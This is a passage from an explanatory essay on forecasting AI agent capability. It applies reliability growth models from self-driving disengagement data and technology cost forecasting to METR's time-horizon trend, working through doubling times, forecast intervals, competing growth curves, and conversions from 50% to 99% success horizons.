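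The table assumes that use is the only source of improvement, which is probably too strict. Cars also get better sensors and faster computers that don't depend on the fleet's own miles. The two causes are hard to separate because cumulative production usually rises smoothly with time. The Second World War is a useful exception because governments raised production abruptly. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies (2020)* cites a study of American military products from that period, in which growing experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

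If the same split held for the fleet in the table, half of its past progress would continue by itself. After five years of testing at a constant rate, it would drive about 60,000 miles between failures, compared with 160,000 if only time mattered and 22,900 if only use did. Wartime factories differ greatly from self-driving software, so the exact split is a guess, but the factory evidence is still a reasonable basis for doubting both extremes.

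### Growth models on self-driving data

California's disengagement reports let statisticians try these models on autonomous systems. Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, used the reports of Waymo, which had driven about 1.4 million miles, and Cruise, which had driven about 141,000. No other company had driven 10,000. He put miles on the horizontal axis because early road testing was irregular and took up only a small part of each month, so disengagements did not occur at random over calendar time.

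Merkel fitted two models to failure data from Waymo and Cruise. In the Musa-Okumoto model, each failure that engineers find cuts the failure rate by the same percentage. The Gompertz model is S-shaped, with few failures found at first, then many, then few again. Musa-Okumoto fitted better, with a standard error (the typical gap between curve and data) of 2.5 for both companies, compared with 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise under Gompertz.

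Merkel then fitted the curves to the first two-thirds of the months and compared them with the whole record. The software found no plausible Gompertz curve. The Musa-Okumoto curve predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, but its standard errors rose only to about 2.9 and 2.8. Merkel calls this surprisingly good, which is fair given how rough the data are. But two companies are a small sample, the confidence intervals were wide, and neither company was yet ready to remove its safety drivers, so the result is little evidence of whether the curve holds at the reliability that driverless service needs.

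The mileage data were also incomplete, since the California reports leave out simulation and driving in other states, and Waymo was moving much of its road testing to Arizona. Fixes from the unreported testing presumably went into the California cars. If a company's true testing grew a hundredfold while its California miles grew tenfold, an apparent slope of 0.4 is really 0.2. Merkel suggests that simulation may mostly multiply the value of real miles, since engineers often build simulated scenes from real disengagements. In that case road miles would still be a fair measure of effort, but he leaves the question open.

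To avoid relying on a single curve, Zhao and colleagues fitted eight growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports, which covered 528 disengagements. After each disengagement, every model forecast the distance to the next one from the earlier data alone. The researchers then compared each model's several hundred forecasts with the actual distances.

They checked the track records in two ways:

- Calibration: if a model gives many events a 30% chance, about 30% of them should happen. Most of the models turned out to be consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic.
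- Accuracy: a model scores better than its rival if it gave a higher probability to the distances that the cars actually drove.

They also corrected each model's later forecasts using its past errors, which they call recalibration. For example, if a model had usually predicted distances that were too long, the correction shortened its next predictions. Most of the models agreed much more closely afterwards. At the end of the series, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles, or a mean of about 10,000 to 11,500 miles if every mile carries the same risk.

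This is a better procedure than choosing the curve that fits best, and anyone with a long enough record can use it. It is weaker here because Waymo reported mileage only by month, so Zhao and colleagues had to place the disengagements at random within each month. They repeated this to see how much the random placement affected the results.

Even with a good track record, a forecast can be wrong about the latest software, because an update can make the car much worse and the curve won't change until the next failure, which may cause harm. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend growth models for planning tests but reject them for deciding whether a car is safe. They add that as the software improves, safety drivers may trust it more, pay less attention and miss moments when they should take over, so some of the fall in disengagements could be due to the drivers' inattention.

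Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, returned to calendar time. They used the same two years of disengagement data as Pan and colleagues, up to November 2019, and modelled the rate per thousand miles as a function of the date. Miles driven are included in the failure rate but not in the horizontal axis, so a month with few miles counts as much progress as a month with many.

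| Company | Miles (thousands) | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles, start to end of the two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710 | 224 | about 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 1,279 | 154 | 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 191 | 43 | 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 98 | 58 | steady at about 0.6 |

Pony AI's disengagement rate fell a hundredfold, halving every 3.6 months on average. If that continued for another two years, the rate would be one disengagement per million miles. But all the disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little, so the high starting rate and the halving time calculated from it are uncertain.

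Hong and colleagues also fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, to check whether the standard formulas were adequate. By the usual measure of fit, which penalises extra parameters, the spline did best for every company except Zoox. The best standard formula was Gompertz for Waymo and Cruise, Weibull (another curve that levels off) for Pony AI, and Musa-Okumoto for Zoox. Merkel, in contrast, clearly preferred Musa-Okumoto. The results may differ because the later study covers other years and uses dates instead of miles.

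For Waymo, Gompertz scored 2,769.70 and Musa-Okumoto 2,769.78 (lower is better), a difference far too small to be meaningful. But the two curves diverge quickly after the data end. Calculated from the published parameters, the Gompertz curve goes from one disengagement per 18,000 miles in November 2019 to about one per 90,000 two years later. A Musa-Okumoto curve that rose from 10,000 to 18,000 miles per disengagement over the study would reach only 26,000 by then, because in that model the distance between failures grows linearly. The spline can't show which projection is better, because it describes the data it was fitted to and has no rule for extrapolating beyond them.

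The study tested no forecasts, so it can't show which of these curves would have predicted better. Later researchers have had little other data to work with. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR (2025)*, a paper about the shortage of AI reliability data, still uses these two years of disengagements as a main example of data on whole systems.

### Extending a growth curve past the end of testing

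The US military has used reliability growth curves for longer than anyone in self-driving, and its advisers are sceptical about using them to forecast. The National Research Council panel considered the curves reasonable for budgeting test hours before development, if the assumed slope comes from similar systems. It also accepted them for combining results from several tests into an estimate of current reliability, but doubted that they beat ordinary regression for simply fitting a curve.

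The panel did not support using the models to predict when a system will reach its target, or how reliable it will be on a given date, unless somebody first validates them thoroughly. It also expected that validation would regularly show that the models can't predict "past the very near future".

Test hours are not all comparable. If engineers test a system in the cold, fix what breaks and then test it in the heat, its failure rate may go up even though it has fewer faults than before. Easy laboratory tests can also inflate early reliability figures, so that reliability seems to fall when testing moves to realistic conditions. A self-driving company that moves from suburbs to a city centre has the same problem, and one that adds features halfway through testing will see more failures from the new parts.

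Growth curves also have no ceiling, but real programmes reach one because some faults are too expensive to fix and some fixes only partly work. Suppose engineers will never fix the faults behind 20% of a system's failures, and their fixes remove 80% of the other failures. Then 20% + 0.8 × 20%, or 36%, of the original failure rate will remain however long they test. Without a redesign, the time between failures can't rise above 2.8 times its starting value, although Duane's formula predicts a tenfold gain if testing continues long enough.

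The panel did not carry out a validation, so its expectation about validation is a judgement. The self-driving studies are a small test of that judgement and don't contradict it. Zhao and colleagues forecast only as far as the next disengagement, and Merkel forecast the last third of a short record. Growth models can work this far ahead and still fail over the several years that a forecaster cares about, because errors grow with the length of the forecast.

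### Choosing an axis

Accumulated use is the better axis when most of the improvement comes from finding and fixing the system's own faults, and when the forecaster has a complete record of the testing. It is especially useful when the amount of testing is about to change, for example because a company has announced a bigger fleet or run out of money. The forecaster then also has to forecast use, and errors in that forecast carry over into the reliability forecast.

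Calendar time is better when progress comes mainly from outside the project, such as from cheaper chips or general research, or when nobody publishes the amount of use. It can also stand in for use while testing grows at a steady percentage and seems likely to continue doing so, but the forecaster should then state the growth the projection assumes. For example, if the forecast is "the failure rate will halve every 15 months if the company keeps doubling its mileage every 6 months", readers know to stop relying on it if mileage stops doubling at that rate.

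A forecaster can check whether an axis is wrong by plotting the logarithm of the failure rate from the same data twice, once against the date and once against the logarithm of total use. The charts will differ most clearly where the amount of testing changed sharply. If reliability improves with use, the calendar line will bend there and the use line will stay straight. If it improves with time, the use line will bend instead, becoming steeper when testing slows because reliability keeps improving while few miles are added.

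A pause in testing is even more informative. Suppose that the fleet with 10,000 miles between failures stops driving for 15 months. When the fleet returns, the calendar trend predicts 20,000 miles between failures, and the use trend still predicts 10,000. Over the next 300,000 miles, that means about 15 failures under the calendar trend and about 30 under the use trend, a difference that is usually large enough to see. The comparison fails if engineers ran simulations during the pause, because the mileage record doesn't include that use.

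Forecasters should plot the recent failure rate for these checks instead of Duane's running average, which smooths over bends in the trend. Suppose a fleet has 50 failures in its first 100,000 miles, 20 in the next 100,000 and 20 in the 100,000 after that. The running average rises from 2,000 miles per failure to 2,857 and then to 3,333, so the fleet appears to improve steadily. But it had one failure every 5,000 miles in both the second and third stretches, so it did not improve between them.

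### What accumulated use could mean for an AI agent

METR plots time horizons against model release dates. For an agent, the equivalent of test miles could be deployment, training data or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model).

Failures in deployment don't lead to improvements in the same way as failures on the road, though deployment seems the closest equivalent to miles driven. Engineers can study the recording when a self-driving car disengages and then change the software, but a developer may never hear about a mistake an agent makes in somebody's office. The model doesn't change unless the developer collects such failures and trains the next version on them, so the developer could learn a lot or nothing from a billion tasks. Even if the developer did learn from them, outsiders couldn't fit the curve without a public record like California's.

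Practice tasks in training are a better match for test, analyse and fix. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. A forecaster could use the number of attempts, if developers published it. But the attempts aren't interchangeable. A million coding exercises probably do little to improve an agent that books travel, just as suburban miles do little to prepare a self-driving car for a city centre.

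Compute is easier to count and compare across models. Suppose developers quadruple training compute every year and time horizons double every 6 months, which is also a factor of four a year. A power law with an exponent of 1 would then describe how the horizon grows with compute. If compute growth slowed to 1.5 times a year and the power law still held, each doubling of the horizon would take about 20 months. The two-hour agent from the earlier example would reach a horizon of one working month in 11 years instead of a little over 3.

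That calculation attributes all of the progress to compute. If half of it came from better training methods that kept arriving at the old pace, the doubling time would lengthen only to about 9 months, and the agent would reach a working month in about 5 years. The answer depends heavily on how much each factor contributed. As in Sahal's problem, but with more variables, this can't be inferred from the dates, because compute, data, research staff and methods have all been growing together.

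Comparing models that came out at about the same time but used very different amounts of compute would help separate the effect of compute from that of date. If time horizons grew in a stable proportion to compute, compute would explain part of the trend. That curve would still describe capability at 50% success, and forecasters would need a separate one for failures at the reliability level where people stop supervising.

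None of the reliability growth studies of self-driving cars applied its method to agents. Hong and colleagues say that their method could work for other AI systems, given a suitable definition of the time scale and of the events to count, but nobody has settled those definitions for agents. Until somebody does, a doubling time for agents describes a trend across the dates of past releases, and it rests on the unstated assumption that developers' spending on compute, data and research will keep growing as it did.

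## Projecting a fixed doubling time a few months ahead

A forecaster can project AI time horizons a few months ahead without knowing much about what drives their growth, because almost any reasonable curve fitted to the same data gives almost the same answer over that period. Short projections are therefore fairly safe, but a correct one is weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

### Why short projections agree

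Suppose again that the two-hour agent's horizon doubles every six months. After three months, or half a doubling, the horizon has grown by a factor of 2^0.5 = 1.41, to 2 hours 50 minutes. Now suppose the horizon instead rises along a straight line that starts at the same speed. An exponential curve initially grows by ln 2, or 0.69, of its value per doubling time, so the line reaches 1 + 0.69 × 0.5 = 1.35 times the starting horizon, or 2 hours 42 minutes. No existing test could detect this eight-minute difference.

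| Doublings ahead | Exponential | Straight line, same starting slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.69 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.39 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.77 | 4.2 |

Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon paper, wrote for METR that the error bars on its estimates have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. The exponential and the straight line don't differ by a factor of two until about 2.4 doublings have passed, which takes more than 14 months for the two-hour agent.

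Errors in the doubling time are just as hard to detect at first. In six months, the agent's two-hour horizon would grow to 5.7 hours with a doubling time of 4 months, or 3.6 hours with a doubling time of 7 months. If METR then measured the horizon at 4.5 hours, with an error bar from 2.25 to 9 hours, both forecasts would fall inside it. The gap between the forecasts grows by 1/4 − 1/7, or about a ninth of a doubling, per month, so they differ by a factor of two only after about nine months. After two years, the forecasts are 128 and 22 hours.

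### How the doubling time depends on the window

METR's estimates differ this much because they cover different periods. In January 2026 METR published three doubling times for the same series, differing only in the earliest models they include. The last two columns of the table below apply each doubling time to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025 with a measured horizon of 320 minutes.

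| Models released since | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

A trend fitted to a short window follows the current pace more closely but relies on few models. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) says that six data points drove METR's first estimate that growth had sped up in 2024. The post predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

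Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. For that date, the three doubling times gave predicted horizons of 6.9, 7.9 and 9.4 hours, and a straight line with the 131-day starting slope gave 7.4 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. All four predictions fall inside that interval, so the result does not help in choosing between the windows. Lee concludes that nobody can yet tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artifact.

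The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models in the two fits were mostly the same. The estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new set an improvement, but thinks its mix of difficulty is slightly different.

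Long tasks add another uncertainty, because METR has timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relies on estimates for the rest. Kwa reports a colleague's warning that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the measured acceleration in 2025. Suppose a series shows eight doublings in two years, but the estimates make the latest horizon twice as long as it should be, so the true growth is seven doublings. A projection two years ahead will then be four times too high, because the starting value is doubled and the overestimated growth rate adds another doubling.

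METR's chart ends in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Outsiders who refit the data from 2023 onward get about the same doubling time as METR. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) estimate a doubling time of 129 days in *The Customer Is the Builder* and call their projections extrapolation, not a forecast.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's newest evidence on pace, a report of 5 November based on internal data and interviews at Anthropic. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate uses an index of benchmark scores on well-defined tasks, so it doesn't provide a new doubling time for horizons. If horizons did speed up by the same factor, a doubling time of six months would shrink to between 2 and 4.6 months. After a year, the two-hour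 agent would be at 12 hours with the slower doubling time and 128 hours with the faster one.

A forecaster also has to decide whether such a speed-up is a one-off jump or a lasting increase in pace. A jump, like a higher starting horizon, brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time, while a doubling of the pace halves the time left until each one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models METR included rule it out.

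Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

### An interval from past forecasting errors

Every forecast so far has been a single number, or several numbers from different windows. To attach an interval, a forecaster needs to know how wrong such projections usually are. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for falling technology costs with a model called a random walk with drift. On a logarithmic scale,

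next value = present value + average step + random shock

The usual method fits a straight line to the data and treats each point's distance from the line as temporary noise, so if one model beats the line, later models are expected to return to it. In a random walk, shocks are permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest value.

The choice of starting point can move a projected date by years. METR's original paper extended the 2019–2025 trend line to a horizon of one working month in 2030. Later models had longer horizons than that line predicted. Starting instead from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, with the same 196-day doubling time, gives the summer of 2028.

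The error of a random-walk forecast has two sources. The first is the new shocks that arrive between now and the target date. If *K* is the typical size of a shock over one month, the shocks over *τ* months have a variance of K² × τ. The second is that the forecaster estimated the average step from a limited record. With a record of *T* months the error in the monthly step has a variance of K² ÷ T, and because the mistake repeats every month it grows to K² × τ² ÷ T. Adding the two and taking the square root gives

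typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/T)

Close to the present, new shocks cause most of the forecast error, which grows slowly, roughly with the square root of time. The error in the estimated slope contributes as much as the shocks do when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back. Beyond that, the slope error contributes more, and the total error grows almost in proportion to how far ahead the forecast reaches.

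Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date as if the later data were unknown. They used yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. For each possible starting year, they estimated the average step from only the previous five changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

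The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted value, so the typical error was about 1.4 times as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explain this by correlated shocks, meaning that one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. At longer distances, real progress tended to be slightly slower than the forecast. Errors also fell as they lengthened the record from 4 years to 16, which is evidence for fitting a long record rather than only the latest burst of progress.

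The test favours the method because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, those whose improvement over the whole record was not statistically significant. One of these was nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which trends would last, so people who extrapolate a promising trend probably make larger errors than the test found. The remaining trends did include some sudden changes of pace, and the measured errors include their effect.

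### A worked example on METR's series

The method can be tried on six models in METR's January table. The months in the table below come from the models' release dates. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon went from 3.5 to 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings in 32.4 months, or a doubling time of five months.

| Step | Months | Doublings measured | Doublings at the average pace | Difference |
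|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (3.5 min) to its November 2023 version (3.6) | 7.8 | 0.04 | 1.57 | −1.5 |
| To Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60) | 15.6 | 4.06 | 3.15 | +0.9 |
| To OpenAI's o3 (121) | 1.7 | 1.01 | 0.34 | +0.7 |
| To GPT-5 (214) | 3.7 | 0.82 | 0.75 | +0.1 |
| To Claude Opus 4.5 (320) | 3.6 | 0.58 | 0.72 | −0.1 |

Farmer and Lafond had evenly spaced yearly data, but AI models come out at irregular intervals. We can allow for that by squaring each difference, dividing each square by the number of months in its step, adding the five results and dividing the total by four (one less than the number of steps). The square root of that is *K*, here 0.40 doublings for a single month.

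The last input is a multiplier that sets the width of the interval. With a long record, an 80% interval extends 1.28 typical errors to each side. Five steps give only a rough estimate of the noise, so the multiplier rises to 1.53, from the Student t distribution, which statisticians use for small samples.

Twelve months ahead, the typical error is 0.40 × √(12 + 144/32.4), or 1.6 doublings. Multiplying by 1.53 gives 2.5 doublings, a factor of 5.5 in each direction.

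| Months after November 2025 | Central forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 hours | 4 to 17 hours |
| 6 | 12 hours | 4 to 38 hours |
| 12 | 28 hours | 5 to 157 hours |
| 24 | 151 hours | 10 to 2,300 hours |

The two-year forecast ranges from a long day's work to more than a working year. If the errors are also 1.4 times as large as the formula gives, as they were in the backtests, the one-year interval widens to roughly 3 to 300 hours. For the date of Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives 7.5 hours, with an interval of 4 to 15 hours that includes METR's estimate of 12.

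These intervals may be too wide. Two of the five steps, the stall in 2023 and the jump to o3, account for nine tenths of the estimated noise. Some of the jump is probably measurement error, which doesn't accumulate as real shocks do. The lower ends are also too low, because the record horizon can't fall when a weaker model comes out. But the noise is about what one would expect for a technology improving this fast. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable. In their data, DNA sequencing improved fastest, with its cost halving about every ten months. Its typical shock over a year was a factor of 2.3, compared with 2.6 for METR's series.

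### Curves that agree about the past

The random walk allows for noise and for a badly estimated slope, but it still assumes that the average step stays the same. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, asked whether the data support that assumption over the alternatives.

Moss used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. An exam result depends on the student's ability and on how hard the questions were, and the method estimates both at once. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions, with difficulties that depend partly on how long the tasks take people. Moss then fitted four curves to ability over time:

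- a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon;
- a quadratic curve, in which growth speeds up;
- a power law, which can speed up or slow down;
- a saturating curve, which levels off at a ceiling.

All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out results were close together, and their stated probabilities were about equally accurate. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. But the curves give very different dates for distant milestones, here at 50% success:

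| Curve | One-month horizon: average date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon: average date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
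| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic curve are ten months apart at a horizon of one month and 31 months apart at 125 years, a length that matters in some forecasts of automated programming. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. The data left the estimate of that date almost exactly where Moss's starting assumption had put it, so they held no information about it. The intervals in the table are also too narrow, as Moss says, because the calculation treats the human times as exact. (Moss also recalculates the 80% horizons and finds them much shorter than METR's, which some METR staff dispute.)

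A METR researcher replied that the series goes back to 2019, and that the more exotic curves would fit the early models badly. Moss then refitted all the data and found that the curves again had similar scores, though the early models create a visible kink in the trend that no single smooth curve fits well. A longer record does narrow the choice of curve, but the kink is a reason to doubt that the pace before 2023 is much of a guide to the pace after 2026.

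METR prefers the exponential because straight-line and hyperbolic growth fitted the 2019–2025 data clearly worse, and because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. METR adds on its page of current measurements that fitting an S-curve to data from before the bend is unstable, since small changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes METR's conclusion. It fits an S-curve to METR's horizons and argues that the data support a plateau about as well as they support continued growth. It proposes that gains from bigger models and more data have levelled off, while rapid improvements in reasoning kept overall capability rising for a while.

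Neither side can settle this with the present data, because a logistic S-curve starts out as an exponential and then falls below it by a fraction equal to the horizon divided by the ceiling. If horizons level off at 100 hours, the S-curve is only 10% below the exponential at 10 hours and 20% below at 20 hours. The gap reaches a factor of two, the size of METR's usual error, only at 50 hours, halfway to the ceiling. On METR's chart, a ceiling would become visible only shortly before growth slowed sharply.

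METR is therefore right that the ceiling is impossible to estimate, but that doesn't show there is no ceiling. The size of the next few measurements won't settle the matter either, because METR's tasks can't measure values above 16 hours.

### When equal doublings are not equal steps

Even a perfectly straight line on METR's chart would leave open what a doubling means. The re-analysis by Nguyen and Fithian that found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes deals with this problem. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data decide, in three steps:

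1. They gave each task a difficulty and each AI system an ability, so that the chance of success depends on the gap between them.
2. They fitted one flexible curve, shared by all the systems, that converts human time into expected difficulty.
3. They read off each system's horizon as the human time at which the curve reaches a difficulty that gives the system an even chance.

They tested the result by repeatedly holding back a fifth of the task families and predicting the outcomes from the rest. Their models beat an improved version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy scores. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these systems, the new horizon estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals.

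In the worked example above, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is 6.5 doublings, 3.1 of them below 30 minutes, so nearly half of the growth since 2023 was in a range where longer tasks were hardly harder. But Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their ability scores directly, on a suitably stretched scale, and the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

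A forecast that ability will keep rising at the same rate is better supported than a forecast that agents will complete month-long tasks by a certain date. The second forecast also requires difficulty to keep rising by the same amount with each doubling of task length beyond about 30 hours, the longest tasks in the data. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why it should. An agent with a 40-hour horizon that doubles every six months would normally reach 167 hours in about a year. If difficulty rises twice as fast per doubling over that range, reaching 167 hours will take two years. If difficulty barely rises, as between 2 and 30 minutes, a single release could cover the whole range. METR's chart would show a stall in the first case and a leap in the second, even though ability grew at the same rate.

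### How far ahead to project

Forecasters can choose how far ahead to project before they see the forecast. They first decide how large an error they can accept for the forecast to be useful, then use the error formula to find when the interval exceeds it. The table below shows how many months it takes an 80% interval to reach a factor of four in each direction, for a series with ten measured steps. The noise, *K*, is the typical one-month shock, measured in doublings.

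| Noise | One-year record | Three-year record | Six-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 months | 29 months | 35 months |
| 0.4 | 8 months | 10 months | 11 months |
| 0.8 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

For a noisy series, a longer record hardly helps, but better measurements help much more. METR's larger task set cut the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. With the noise and five steps of METR's series, the limit on how far ahead the trend can be projected is eight or nine months. If the forecast has to be right within a factor of two, the limit falls to about two and a half months. These are all upper limits, because errors in the backtests were larger than the formula predicts.

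The forecast distance should also be short compared with the length of the record, whatever the noise. The uncertain slope accounts for a quarter of the squared error at a third of the record's length, and for half at the full length. The 20 months in the first column therefore deserve little trust, because the record covers only one year. The record should go back as far as one consistent measure allows, unless the forecaster can name an event that changed the pace.

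Besides noise, projections are limited by the chance that the curve may bend. Forecasters can check for this by repeating the projection with the shortest and longest defensible windows, then with an S-curve and an accelerating curve. They should stop projecting where the answers differ by more than the decision can tolerate. On Moss's figures, if a difference of ten months matters, that point comes before a one-month horizon, and it comes earlier still for a forecaster who considers the S-curve plausible.

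Plotting the trend against accumulated use is a weaker check than it seems. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* compared forecasts based on dates with forecasts based on cumulative production and found that their errors were usually in the same direction and of similar size, so the two can agree and both be wrong.

The trend also depends on compute continuing to grow as it did. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, because both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. When they replace the past growth of compute with OpenAI's own projection, a one-month horizon at 80% success arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The result assumes that software alone can't keep progress going, and the experimental evidence for their theory is limited.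 But companies would announce a compute slowdown in their plans before it showed in test results, so it is one of the few breaks in the trend that a forecaster can anticipate.

When a test runs out of range, some forecasters continue the series with another measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a rise of about five points on the index has corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, a 20-point rise means four doublings, or a horizon 16 times as long. If the true rate were four points per doubling, the horizon would be 32 times as long, and if it were six, only about 10 times. This conversion error grows with every point beyond the range where both measures exist, and it adds to the error of the projection itself.

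Forecasters should record each forecast with its interval and date so that it can be compared with the next measurement. Of ten forecasts with 80% intervals, about eight should contain the result. If only five do, the forecaster has underestimated the noise and should forecast less far ahead next time.

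## Converting a 50% time horizon into a 99% one

METR's trend is for the task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time, but forecasting when an agent can work alone requires the length at which it succeeds at least 99% of the time. METR's published horizons stop at 80%, and a direct test at 99% would take hundreds of tasks of each length. Forecasters therefore fit a success curve to METR's existing tasks and extrapolate it to shorter tasks until it reaches 99%. Several curves fit the data about equally well, but the 99% horizons they give for the same agent can differ by a factor of a hundred.

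### Three success curves

The simplest curve assumes a constant hazard. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Toby Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an AI agent has the same hazard in every minute of human working time, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life.

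Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and an agent that fails any one of them fails the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so the success rate at one length determines the rate at every other length. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

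Ord noticed that people didn't fit this pattern. In METR's data they succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would give them a 6% success rate at 12 hours. Their actual rate was more than 20%.

In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out or that mostly fail when new. It adds a shape parameter, *κ*, to the constant-hazard curve. The hazard is constant if *κ* is 1, rises during the task if *κ* is above 1, and falls if *κ* is below 1. With a *κ* of 0.5, for example, an agent faces half of its total risk in the first quarter of the task.

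Hamilton found that *κ* was below 1 for every AI model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for most of the best ones. For people, it was about 0.37. Larger models had a lower hazard overall, but their *κ* was no closer to the human value. Ord accepted the result within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote that he was persuaded because *κ* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits better.

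The third curve is METR's own log-logistic. The table gives all three formulas, where *t* is again the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of METR's curve.

| Curve | Chance of success on a task of length *t* | Horizon at success rate *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.5^(t ÷ h) | h × log₂(1 ÷ p) |
| Weibull | 0.5^((t ÷ h)^κ) | h × (log₂(1 ÷ p))^(1/κ) |
| Log-logistic | 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β) | h × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(1/β) |

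### One agent, three answers

METR first estimated, using its original task set, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the 80% horizon as only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The 50% horizon is therefore 10.7 times the 80% horizon.

The constant-hazard curve depends only on the 50% horizon, which is 289 minutes. At 99% success, log₂(1 ÷ 0.99) is 0.0145, so the horizon is 289 × 0.0145, or 4.2 minutes.

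The log-logistic curve has two parameters, so it can pass through both points:

1. At 80% success, (1 − p) ÷ p is a quarter, so 4^(1/β) must equal 10.7. That makes 1/β equal to 1.71.
2. At 99% success, (1 − p) ÷ p is 1/99, and 99^1.71 is about 2,590.
3. The 99% horizon is 289 minutes ÷ 2,590, or about 7 seconds.

The same method gives the Weibull curve a *κ* of 0.48 and a 99% horizon of about 2.5 seconds.

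| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| 99% | 4.2 minutes | 7 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.13 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

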